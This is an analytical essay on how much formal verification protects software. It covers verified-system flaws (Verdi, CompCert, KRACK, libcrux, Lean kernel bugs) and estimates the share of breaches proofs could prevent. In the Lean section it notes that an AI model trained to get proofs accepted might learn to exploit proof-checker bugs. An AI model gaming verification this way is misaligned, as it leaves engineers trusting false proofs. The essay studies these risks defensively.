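Access to such a folder depends on a policy, a list of rules that allow or deny requests. Amazon grants a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. Suppose a bank wants its staff to read loan files only from the office, and writes two rules:

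1. Allow staff to read any file in *loans*.
2. Deny reading any file in *loans/private* from outside the office network.

For any request, let S mean that the sender is on the staff, L that the file is in *loans*, P that it is in *loans/private*, and O that the request comes from the office. The policy then amounts to a formula:

allowed = S and L and not (P and not O).

The bank's requirement fails if an allowed request can come from outside the office. A program called a solver therefore looks for values that make this statement true:

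S and L and not (P and not O) and not O.

It finds some, since every part of the statement holds when S and L are true and P and O are false. These values describe an employee at home opening *loans/march.csv*, which is not in the private folder, so the bank has protected only some of its files.

If the bank extends the second rule to everything in *loans*, the statement becomes

S and L and not (L and not O) and not O.

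This can't be true, because L has to be true and O false, which makes "L and not O" true, so the third part fails. The solver reports that no such request exists. This proves it for every employee, file name and network address, including files the bank has not created yet.

Real policies contain text patterns and ranges of addresses, so Amazon's tool, Zelkova, uses solvers that can also handle text and numbers. Such solvers have become much faster. In a comparison that Fisher and colleagues cite, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine. In 2022 Amazon reported a billion solver queries a day.

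Some of these checks need no specification from the customer. Amazon can check every customer's folders for access from outside the account, because that check makes sense for almost any folder, much as a generic proof applies to any program. It would not have helped Capital One, because the account with too much access was the bank's own. Somebody would have had to ask whether the firewall could read customer files.

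A related tool does the same for networks. It turns a customer's routing and firewall rules into a formula and checks whether any message from the internet could reach, for example, the port administrators use to log in. It sends no messages, so it can check a network before anyone switches it on.

A proof about a policy also assumes that the formula matches how Amazon's servers interpret the policy. In 2024 Amazon replaced the program that makes access decisions, about a billion times a second, with a version it had proved correct. Amazon worked for four years to match the old program's behaviour, because any difference could have locked customers out or let strangers in.

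Amazon used methods short of full proof on the storage software itself. Engineers wrote a simple model of what a storage server should do and automatically compared the real program with it over huge numbers of random operations. In 2021 they reported that this and related techniques had stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers. Many of those bugs could have lost or corrupted data and had little to do with attackers.

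Amazon's figures count queries and bugs, not leaks. Even a large fall in leaks would be hard to attribute to proof, because Amazon has also blocked public access to new storage folders by default since April 2023. That change needed no solver and may well have prevented more accidents than proof did.

### Verified cryptography in browsers and Python

Cryptographic code was the first kind of verified software to reach ordinary users in large numbers. In 2017, Firefox began using verified code for one step in setting up secure connections. Google's BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome, followed with arithmetic code that an MIT tool generates along with a proof of its correctness. Most people who have used either browser since then have relied on these proofs.

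Python's case is the most useful here because a known flaw preceded the switch to verified code. In 2022 the researcher Nicky Mouha disclosed a buffer overflow in widely used code for SHA-3, a standard method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-3's designers had written the code, which had contained the flaw for more than a decade, and Python had copied it. Python's developers then replaced their code for SHA-3 and several similar methods with versions proven to be memory-safe and to compute the right answer. The old flaw is grade 1, and the replacement rules out both it and every other memory error in the verified code.

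Any effect of this on break-ins would be hard to detect. The SHA-3 flaw is not known to have caused a break-in, and flaws in basic algorithms were rare in the study by Lazar and colleagues.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

AI has widened the range of software that people try to verify, but the evidence for the benefits of verification is still about flaws rather than incidents. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops the proof language Lean, used Claude to write a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, along with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Anthropic's proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code instead concerns C code that people already run.

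The Lean proof is a strong guarantee against corrupted data, but it provides less security than it may seem to. An attacker can send a decompressor a file that no correct compressor would produce, and the theorem does not cover such files. Protection against them depends mostly on Lean's memory safety and on the unproved software beneath it being correct. The Lean version was also a demonstration. Products still use the C library, and the history of curl's Rust component suggests they may continue to.

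Signal is closer to real use. In 2025 its developers added a new part to the protocol, with proofs that a computer reruns whenever the code changes, so a later edit can't invalidate them unnoticed. DeepMind's project is much larger, but the best evidence of its value is still that its proofs failed on older versions with known flaws.

Attackers known to have read people's Signal messages did so without exploiting those flaws. In February 2025 Google's threat researchers described Russian groups that sent targets a QR code, often disguised as an invitation to a chat group. Scanning it linked the attacker's device to the target's account, and Signal then delivered each new message, correctly encrypted, to both the target and the attacker.

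## Flaws found in software that had been proved correct

The estimates so far assume that a program has every property its makers proved. Several groups have tested this assumption by searching verified software for flaws, and they found dozens, almost all in the specification or in unproved code next to the proved part. Either kind of flaw can let an attacker in, so the protection a proof gives depends on how much of the product it covers and whether its makers proved the right properties.

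### Bugs where proved code meets unproved code

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. The servers have to agree on the order of changes even when messages get lost, and programmers often get the protocols for this wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes whose developers had proved this part correct.

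Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that run the proofs. For comparison, the researchers looked at 555 bugs that users and developers had reported in four unverified systems over one year. Twelve of these were protocol bugs, and every system had at least one.

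One of Verdi's shim bugs was a command injection flaw like the one in the ping example. The server used line breaks and spaces to separate commands, but did not check whether a client's text contained them. If a client requested the value stored under a name that included a line break and a second command, the server would carry out both commands. Verdi's proof was still valid because it was about how the servers agree on commands after receiving them.

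Only one of the 16 bugs was in code that came from the proved part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server built a list of all the requests the first had missed, ran out of stack memory, and crashed. The crash violated no proved property, because none of them limited memory use.

A bug in IronFleet's build tool undermined the proofs themselves. The tool stopped reading the verifier's report after the line with the error count, so it missed a later line showing that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted something false.

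The developers confirmed every problem Fonseca and colleagues reported, but IronFleet's developers did not consider one of them a bug. The researchers had changed seven lines to disable the code that keeps IronFleet from carrying out the same request twice, and the proof still passed. If a bank's program resent a deposit because no reply had arrived, the altered version could credit it twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification did not cover duplicates, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

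IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no shim bugs. This fits the idea that extending a proof to more of the code reduces flaws, though three systems are too few to establish it.

### A verified compiler tested alongside ordinary ones

Most proofs about software assume that the compiler is correct, so a compiler bug can make a program go wrong even if its source code is perfect. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If one version gave a different result from the others, its compiler probably had a bug.

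Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main free compilers. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong programs, all of them in the front end, which processes the C code before the proved stages begin. One affected a function that returns the result of

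−1 ≤ (1 && *x*).

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, probably because it treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which would turn −1 into 4,294,967,295.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field, which is too small for a number such as −44,432, but the description omitted this limit. The tool that handles CompCert's output rejected the instruction, so these bugs did not produce wrong programs.

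Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, though they found errors in these stages in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's lead developer then extended the proof to cover some of the front end, and testing the new version for about six years of processor time revealed no incorrectly compiled programs.

The totals can't be compared fairly, because the researchers concentrated on GCC and LLVM, and CompCert handles only part of C. Later tests of CompCert 2 also found cases where it stopped with an internal error, according to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. Such failures are a nuisance, but they don't produce a faulty program.

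### KRACK: two valid proofs and a broken Wi-Fi standard

WPA2 is the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks used for over a decade. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005, and others proved the same about the method that then encrypts the data. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that can decrypt WPA2 traffic even though both proofs were correct.

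gengstah's *KRACK* describes how an attacker positioned between the phone and the access point exploits the handshake:

1. The phone and the access point exchange random numbers and compute the same key.
2. The access point sends message 3. The phone installs the key and sets its packet counter to the starting value.
3. The phone sends message 4 to confirm, but the attacker blocks it.
4. The access point receives no confirmation, so it sends message 3 again, as the standard requires.
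5. The phone installs the same key again, which resets the counter.

The counter matters because WPA2 computes a stream of bits from the key and the counter, then combines this stream with the packet. The operation is exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. After the reset, the phone encrypts a new packet with a stream it has already used. If the stream is *k* and the two packets are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the attacker records *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*. Combining them cancels the stream:

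*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

Suppose *k* is 0111, *m*₁ is 1010 and *m*₂ is 0110. The attacker sees 1101 and 0001, which combine to 1100. An attacker who can guess *m*₁, perhaps because many connections begin with the same standard text, can combine it with 1100 to get 0110, which is *m*₂, the second packet.

The 2005 proof of the handshake established that the key stays secret, as Vanhoef (2017) explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, and the attacker never does learn it. The proof about encryption assumed that the sender never uses the same counter value twice with one key. The repeated message 3 makes the phone reuse counter values, but the handshake proof did not cover what the phone does with the key after computing it. Nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together.

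The missing property is that a device never resets its counter while using the same key. The phone followed the standard, so its code would still have had the flaw even if it had been proved to match the standard. This makes KRACK a grade 3 case. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack, and used it to prove that certain countermeasures work. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, which helps explain why earlier researchers had analysed its parts separately.

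### Specifications that accept wrong programs

The ten specification errors mentioned at the start come from *IronSpec*, a study by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues. It begins with a mistake beginners often make, which is to specify a sorting function only by requiring each number in the output to be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so a proof checker would accept it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

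The researchers found errors of this kind in all six of the real verified systems they tested. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the specification restricted only some parts of the output, so a function that ignored the message and returned a single zero byte as its encrypted form would have passed verification. Amazon's code appeared to be correct, so the error was not a vulnerability, but a later change could have broken the encryption and still passed.

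One of their methods was to make a specification slightly stricter and rerun the existing proof. If the proof still passes, the code does more than the specification requires, and a person has to decide whether the looser wording was intentional. Across all the specifications they tested, including some with deliberate errors, this method produced 61 warnings, 13 of them false alarms.

One error in a specification can also hide another. QBFT is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on new blocks for a blockchain even if some of them are hostile. In its specification, hostile computers could not forward certain signatures they had received, although real ones could. When the researchers removed this restriction, the safety proof failed, because a second error let hostile computers use signatures they had never received. QBFT's authors confirmed that the combination could violate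 the protocol's main safety property.

In January 2022 the DeFi company Notional Finance learned that its verified smart contract, which handled real money, let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was true of any program, so proving that part ruled out no bugs.

### Leaks through timing

Most proofs about code rely on a simplified model of the processor, in which an instruction only produces its result. Real instructions also take time, and the time can depend on secret data.

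Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, shows how this can defeat even a memory-safety proof. The corrected byte-copying function refuses a request if *n* is too large. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of such a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but it may already have read a byte from beyond the permitted area. If the program uses that byte to decide which data to load next, that data stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who can measure which data loads quickly can work out the byte.

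The theorem that every memory access stays in bounds is still true in the proof's model of the processor, where the out-of-bounds read never happens. To rule out Spectre, a proof would need a model that includes the processor's predictions and cache, and processor makers publish few details of either.

Simpler leaks are easier to prevent. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan describes an automatic check for libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen. The check forbids code from dividing secret numbers, comparing them or using them to choose what to do next. While verifying libcrux, the team found KyberSlash, a leak through the time that hardware takes to divide. It also affected other libraries, whose developers had missed it. But the check covers only the source code, and a compiler can reintroduce a leak when it rearranges the program.

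### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. *Verification Theatre*, by Kobeissi (2026) of the security company Symbolic Software, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications or proofs.

One of the nine flaws made libcrux silently produce wrong results on some types of computer, which caused Signal's new post-quantum protection to fail to decrypt some messages. Another, in hpke-rs, would have led to the same kind of failure as KRACK. Hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and then reused old values with the same key.

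The errors in specifications are the more direct challenge to Cryspen's proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes one in ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. In one step, the program multiplies a number *x* by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor first and then dropping the fraction gives the right rounding. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down) and belongs in the reverse step. For *x* = 1 and *d* = 4:

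- correct: (3,329 + 8) / 16, which gives 208
- in the specification: (3,329 + 1,664) / 16, which gives 312.

The library's actual code gives 208, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and revealed the error. But Cryspen's build settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it, although the documentation listed it as verified. The settings also skipped slow proofs by default, including one that relied on a false claim that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit.

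Cryspen replied before most of these details came out. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code "so far", and that flaws had appeared in the unverified parts, as experience with other projects would suggest. He stressed that libcrux was an early release and not fully verified, and said Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. Symbolic Software published the specification errors in direct response to the claim about verified code.

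Cryspen has since fixed several of the flaws. Its advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed two others in March. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories," according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

Each side has a point. Nobody has shown that libcrux's running code violates a fully machine-checked property, and where the ML-KEM specification had errors, the code was right. But the documentation led users to believe that Cryspen had checked proofs it had skipped. Symbolic Software sells security services and has an interest in the dispute, though anyone can check the rounding error with a calculator. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon. The two projects differed considerably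 in how clearly they described what they had proved and how regularly they reran the proofs.

### AI-written Lean programs and the proof checker

AI makes it easier to attack verified software as well as to write it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of the compression program that Kim Morrison had written with Claude. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for flaws. Claude's tests ran the program 105 million times on varied input and found no memory errors in the Lean code, but two flaws elsewhere.

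The first flaw was in the unproved code that opens ZIP archives. This code reads the size of the contents from the file and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A 156-byte file that gives the size of its contents as several exabytes crashes the program.

The second flaw was in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. This causes a memory error even though the program's own code is memory-safe, and any Lean program that lets an untrusted file determine *n* could be affected. A fix was awaiting approval soon after the post appeared.

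Other flaws affected Lean's proof checking. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to find a bug that could make the kernel, Lean's proof checker, accept any statement as proved. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat.

The next bug was more serious because it also got past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The developers submitted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the underlying bug, according to a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

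In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that did not need a kernel bug. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was enormous, Lean's definition of the function returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof could use both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derive anything from that contradiction. The trick works only if the proof relies on Lean's compiler. Listing a proof's assumptions in Lean shows whether it does. The developers fixed the memory error within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

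These bugs mean that it is not always safe for engineers to accept a machine-written proof that nobody has read. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a dishonest supplier could exploit one deliberately, and an AI model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to do so. Checking a proof with a second, independently written program helps. One such program, nanoda, did not have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, according to Lean (2026). However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. Lean's September release fixed three kernel bugs, apparently including the two from July, and added further checks, according to the notes for version 4.34.0 (2026).

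### How much of the protection survives

| Software | Flaws in unproved code | Flaws in specifications, models or proofs | Flaws in proof tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert, excluding crashes | 6 | 2 | – |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | – |
| Lean compression program | 2 | – | – |

The 11 include the stack overflow in code generated from the proved part of Verdi. The table omits the ten errors reported in IronSpec because that study looked only at specifications.

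In these projects, no one found running code that violated a property a computer had checked. Defenders of formal verification can fairly claim that the proved parts rarely fail and that the remaining flaws are in a smaller area. HACL*, a verified encryption library that Firefox and Linux have used, has the longest record. According to Bhargavan, its developers found errors in its specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the unproved connecting code. The library has about 1,800 lines of this code and 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

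A smaller area is easier to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed mainly at the shim layer, the specifications and the proof tools, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They also argue that a proved component can fail only if there are two matching mistakes, one in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides the first. This argument is weaker if the same AI model writes both the code and the specification, because one misunderstanding could cause both mistakes.

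People can tell where the remaining flaws are only if the makers describe accurately what they proved. Cryspen's documentation was inaccurate about this, and some engineers on DARPA's HACMS programme misunderstood what their tools guaranteed. The size of the unproved part can also be a misleading guide to the risk, because attackers send their input through the code that reads messages and files. That code often has no proof, as was the case in Verdi and the Lean compression program.

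Balancer is the clearest case of a real theft through a flaw in verified software. Its proofs did not include the property the attackers violated. Libcrux's wrong results disrupted Signal, but nobody has publicly linked them to an attack. KRACK and Spectre affected a vast number of devices, yet investigators have not publicly traced a major breach to either. Both attacks leave few traces, so some uses may have gone unnoticed. KRACK cannot be used over the internet because the attacker must be within radio range of the victim.

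## An estimate of the preventable share, and how attackers would respond

If software makers had proved their code correct before releasing it, they would probably have prevented between 5% and 24% of recent data breaches. The lower figure covers only generic proofs, and the higher one includes application-specific proofs. Both figures assume that every organisation runs the proved software and that blocked attackers give up, so the real benefit would be smaller.

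### Building the estimate

About 27% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data began with an exploited vulnerability. In MITRE's sample of exploited flaws, proof could have excluded 18% on a cautious count and 79% on a generous one. Multiplying these figures gives the share of breaches that proof would have stopped at the first step:

27% × 18% ≈ 5%

27% × 79% ≈ 21%.

Leaving out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse would raise the 27% to 31%, and both results by about a seventh.

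Some attackers got in another way but exploited a flaw later, usually to gain administrator privileges. Verizon found exploited vulnerabilities in 32% of breaches across all stages, only one point more than at the first step, so the low estimate stays at 5%. But among incidents where Verizon could see how intruders had gained extra privileges, at least 9% involved an exploit. Applying that 9% to the roughly 61% of breaches that did not begin with a known exploit gives about 5.5% of all breaches. If half of those intruders had no other way to reach the data, and proof would have excluded the flaws they used, the high estimate rises by nearly three points to 24%.

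Other corrections lower the result. Verified software can still have flaws in its specification or in unproved code, and nobody has measured how often these let attackers in. The table below uses two guesses: that proofs stop 90% of the attacks they should stop in theory, and that half of the systems attackers target run the proved code.

| Step | Generic proofs only | With application-specific proofs |
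|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a provable flaw | 5% | 21% |
| Adding provable flaws that attackers needed later | 5% | 24% |
| If proofs stop 90% of these attacks | 5% | 22% |
| If half of the targeted systems also run the proved code | 2% | 11% |

Of the inputs we can estimate from past records, the provable share affects the result most. Raising it from 18% to 79% more than quadruples the result, while the share of breaches that began with an exploit rose by about half between Verizon's last two reports. Adoption could vary even more, from almost nobody to almost everybody, but we can't predict it from past incidents.

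The estimate also depends on the type of organisation. Exploits were the first step in only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases. For a company that rents all its software, the same multiplication gives 1% to 5%.

### One campaign can change the result

The multiplication assumes that every exploited flaw causes about the same number of breaches, which is false. Verizon's data include about 6,170 breaches that began with an exploit. One campaign with 2,700 victims, like the MOVEit thefts, would account for 44% of them.

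If such a campaign used SQL injection, as MOVEit's attackers did, and memory errors caused 18% of the other exploit breaches, generic proofs would have prevented about 3% of all breaches that year. If the campaign had used a memory error instead, the same proofs would have prevented about 15%, so one gang's choice of flaw could change the low estimate fivefold.

The preventable share of losses is even less stable. The 2025 attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer together cost an estimated £2.2 billion. Proof would have prevented 86% of that loss if Jaguar Land Rover's attackers exploited a flaw that proof can rule out, and none of it otherwise. The cryptocurrency thefts suggest that proof might prevent a smaller share of losses than of incidents, although a worm like WannaCry could reverse that in a bad year.

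### If blocked attackers try something else

So far the estimate assumes that an attacker who meets correct code goes home. Suppose instead that proof blocks a share *s* of breaches on paper, and that a fraction *r* of the blocked attackers switch to another route and succeed. The share that proof really prevents is then

*s*(1 − *r*).

For example, suppose there would otherwise be 1,000 breaches in a year, and proof blocks 240 of them. If 80% of the blocked attackers try another route and half of those succeed, *r* is 0.4. Then 96 of the 240 breaches happen anyway, and proof prevents 144, or 14.4% of the total. If *r* were 0.8, proof would prevent less than 5%.

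The value of *r* is probably higher for generic proofs than for application-specific ones. An attacker who can no longer use a memory error can look for a command injection flaw in the same product, which takes many of the same skills. Groups that specialise in exploits move from flaw to flaw. Clop, the gang behind the MOVEit thefts, later ran a campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, according to SecurityWeek.

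Attackers can also switch victims. If only half of the companies that use a product install the proved version, a gang can use the same exploit against the other half. The companies that installed it are better protected, but the total number of breaches may hardly fall.

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Researchers who studied about a hundred projects that made particular crimes harder to commit saw crime move elsewhere in roughly a quarter of their observations. About as often, they saw crime decrease outside the area that the project covered. But computer attackers can switch targets more easily than burglars, because they can try thousands of distant machines in an afternoon.

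### What happened after chip cards

Payment cards are a closer comparison, because banks made one kind of fraud much harder and left another open. The chip in a card generates a new code for each purchase, so a criminal gains little by copying the code. The chip gives no protection when someone types a stolen card number into a website. In many countries that introduced chips in the 2000s, the rate of fraud in such remote purchases rose significantly immediately afterwards, according to Fumiko Hayashi, a payments economist at the Kansas City Fed.

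The United States began its move to chips in 2015 and did not see the same surge. Hayashi found that remote fraud on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards had already risen from 14.3 cents per $100 spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 cents over the two after that, so it grew no faster after chips than before.

Hayashi suggests two explanations. American banks and shops already had fairly advanced defences against online fraud by 2015, which other countries had lacked when they introduced chips. American criminals also had less reason to switch, because counterfeiting still worked. Cards kept their magnetic stripes, so a criminal could copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the shop's terminal would read the stripe instead. In a companion article for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi found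 that counterfeit fraud on the same networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. In Australia and France, it was around 0.1 cents.

Unproved software that stays in use would resemble the magnetic stripe on payment cards, because attackers don't need a new method as long as enough of it remains. If few attackers switch methods, that may only mean that the remedy hasn't worked yet.

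It is also hard to tell whether chips caused the rise in online fraud where it did occur. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that merchants and card networks in the United States disagreed about this, and that the shift to online fraud seemed to start before chips were common. Online shopping was also growing quickly. Remote debit spending on the three networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so total fraud on that spending would have risen fivefold even at a constant rate.

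Losses from a crime can rise despite a defence aimed at it. The Atlanta Fed (2019) reports that losses from lost or stolen British cards rose from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017, although a thief is supposed to need the PIN to use one.

None of these figures gives a value for *r*, but they suggest what affects it. Australia and France later reduced their online fraud rates by checking customers' identity more strictly and monitoring payments in real time. Criminals who switch to another route succeed less often when that route is also defended. Proof would therefore prevent more breaches at a company that already requires a second factor at login than at one that doesn't.

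### From email to the telephone

Mandiant's investigations may show attackers switching from email to phone calls. Email phishing fell from 14% of first steps in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11%. Mandiant notes that live conversations are much harder for automated defences to stop, which would give attackers a reason to switch.

The evidence that attackers switch methods is weaker than it looks. The figures are shares of a total, so one can fall and another rise even if no attacker changes methods. They also don't show whether the attackers who now make calls used to send emails.

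AI could raise *r* by making deception easier. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale, while most AI attacks on software existed only in research. That contrast has since weakened. In April 2026, Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that both governments and criminals were using AI to attack systems. Proof would prevent some of the attacks on software but none of those on people.

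The most careful measurements of AI's persuasiveness come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people discussed an issue or a donation in writing with either an AI system or a person. AI shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the topics and could earn bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

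AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed, so the advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver quickly. That may matter less in a phone call. Asking someone for a donation also differs from asking an employee for access that company rules forbid. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could remove a long-standing limit on scams, the number of people available to run them.

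Studies of phishing offer similar but qualified evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, against 3.77 for a comparison set, and found the more personal messages less suspicious. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used identical scam scripts with human and synthetic voices, and concluded that the cues people use to recognise a real person no longer suit modern synthetic speech. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that cheaper messages are not all equally convincing, and its participants knew they were judging simulated phishing. Ratings like these don't measure how often an employee would let an attacker in, which an estimate of *r* would need.

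### Exploits are cheap to repeat

There is a good argument that *r* is low. Once attackers have found a flaw in a widely used product, they can use it against many targets at once, as Schneier points out. Deceiving people usually takes separate work for each company. Losing an exploit may therefore set attackers back more than that exploit's share of breaches suggests.

Suppose a gang spends $1 million finding a flaw and uses it to rob 2,000 companies, or $500 per company. Getting into a company by phone costs $5,000, including failed calls. If proof removes the flaw, the gang can rob only 200 companies with the same budget, so *r* is 0.1. But if AI callers cut the cost to $1,000 per company, the gang can rob 1,000, and *r* rises to 0.5.

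These numbers are invented to illustrate that *r* depends on the relative cost of the two methods, and AI is changing both costs. Some of the alternatives can also reach many victims. Criminals can try stolen passwords automatically on thousands of accounts, and a break-in at one supplier can expose all its customers. The argument is strongest for groups like Clop, whose business depends on robbing many companies through the same flaw, and weakest for spies who want one particular target and will try any method that might work.

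### Verified software that few people used

Software makers have often ignored verified code even when it was free. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for setting up secure connections, but most developers stayed with OpenSSL. One reason, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, is that switching would have required them to rewrite their applications. CompCert, the verified compiler, can produce slower programs than competing compilers do, according to the same essay.

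AI can remove some of these obstacles. It can adapt verified code to fit existing applications, for example, or update a proof when a program changes. According to the essay, organisational inertia will probably last longer. Companies that run power plants or hospitals are reluctant to install even urgent patches, and replacing a whole component is a bigger risk. Incentives are also a problem, because everyone who uses a free library benefits from a proof, but its maintainers have to do most of the work.

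Old software is even harder to prove correct. Banks and governments rely on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s that exists in many incompatible versions. A proof about source code needs an exact definition of the language, and a 1990s attempt at one covered only about 40% of COBOL. Proving properties of the compiled program avoids this problem because, as Keles points out, programs in every language end up as the same kind of machine instructions. But someone still has to work out what the old program was supposed to do, and the people who wrote it may have left long ago.

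Schneier notes that many internet-connected devices have no security team to update their software, so devices like the unsupported modems that Verizon found will probably never run code proved correct.

### When verification pays for itself

Even a small reduction in risk can justify the cost of a proof. In *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, Gligor, Perrig and Basin suggest isolating a few small, security-critical parts of a large product and proving only those correct. They consider a pessimistic case in which attackers move to the remaining flaws.

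Gligor and colleagues give an example in which a product has 1,994 flaws that attackers could use, and its maker eliminates three. The probability of a breach falls by 3/1,991, or about 0.15%. Proving three components of 72,500 lines each, at $40 a line, costs $8.7 million. They assume that each customer loses about the same amount every year from three breaches. A reduction of 0.15% then saves each customer about $13,000 a year, so 332 customers would together save the cost of the proofs within two years.

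The assumed losses seem high, since few companies suffer three expensive breaches every year through one product. The savings also go to the customers while the maker pays for the proofs, so the maker has to charge more. But the example shows that verification could be well worth the money without being a decisive win for defenders, even if customers remained 99.85% as likely to suffer a breach as before.

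### How fast proof became cheap

The cost of proving code correct was falling before AI models could write proofs. Gligor and colleagues put it at $362 per line of code for seL4 and under $40 for EverCrypt, a later cryptographic library, though the projects differ too much for an exact comparison.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates how much further AI could reduce the effort. Like Heiser, the essay assumes that effort grows with the square of a program's length. If proving *L* lines took *P* person-years, then proving *n* lines takes

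*P* × (*n*/*L*)².

The essay bases its estimate on seL4, which took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines. If effort grows with the square of a program's length, 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The essay describes a speed-up of between three and ten times as most plausible over the next few years, and advises against trying to prove existing programs correct when they are anywhere near 500,000 lines.

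Projects from late 2026 suggest that this speed-up was much too low. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Anthropic's 123 libraries (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET gives an average of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

For a rough comparison, we can assume that Anthropic proved one 5,000-line program for each of the 123 libraries. By the essay's formula, each proof would take 5 person-years without AI, for a total of 615. Anthropic lists 15 authors. Even if all of them had worked full-time on the proofs for a year, they would have been about 41 times as productive as the formula predicts.

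This difference arises partly because most of Anthropic's proofs are generic, while the seL4 proof covers the kernel's whole specification. But DeepMind's four-week project on Signal involved much more than memory safety, so large speed-ups are not limited to generic proofs.

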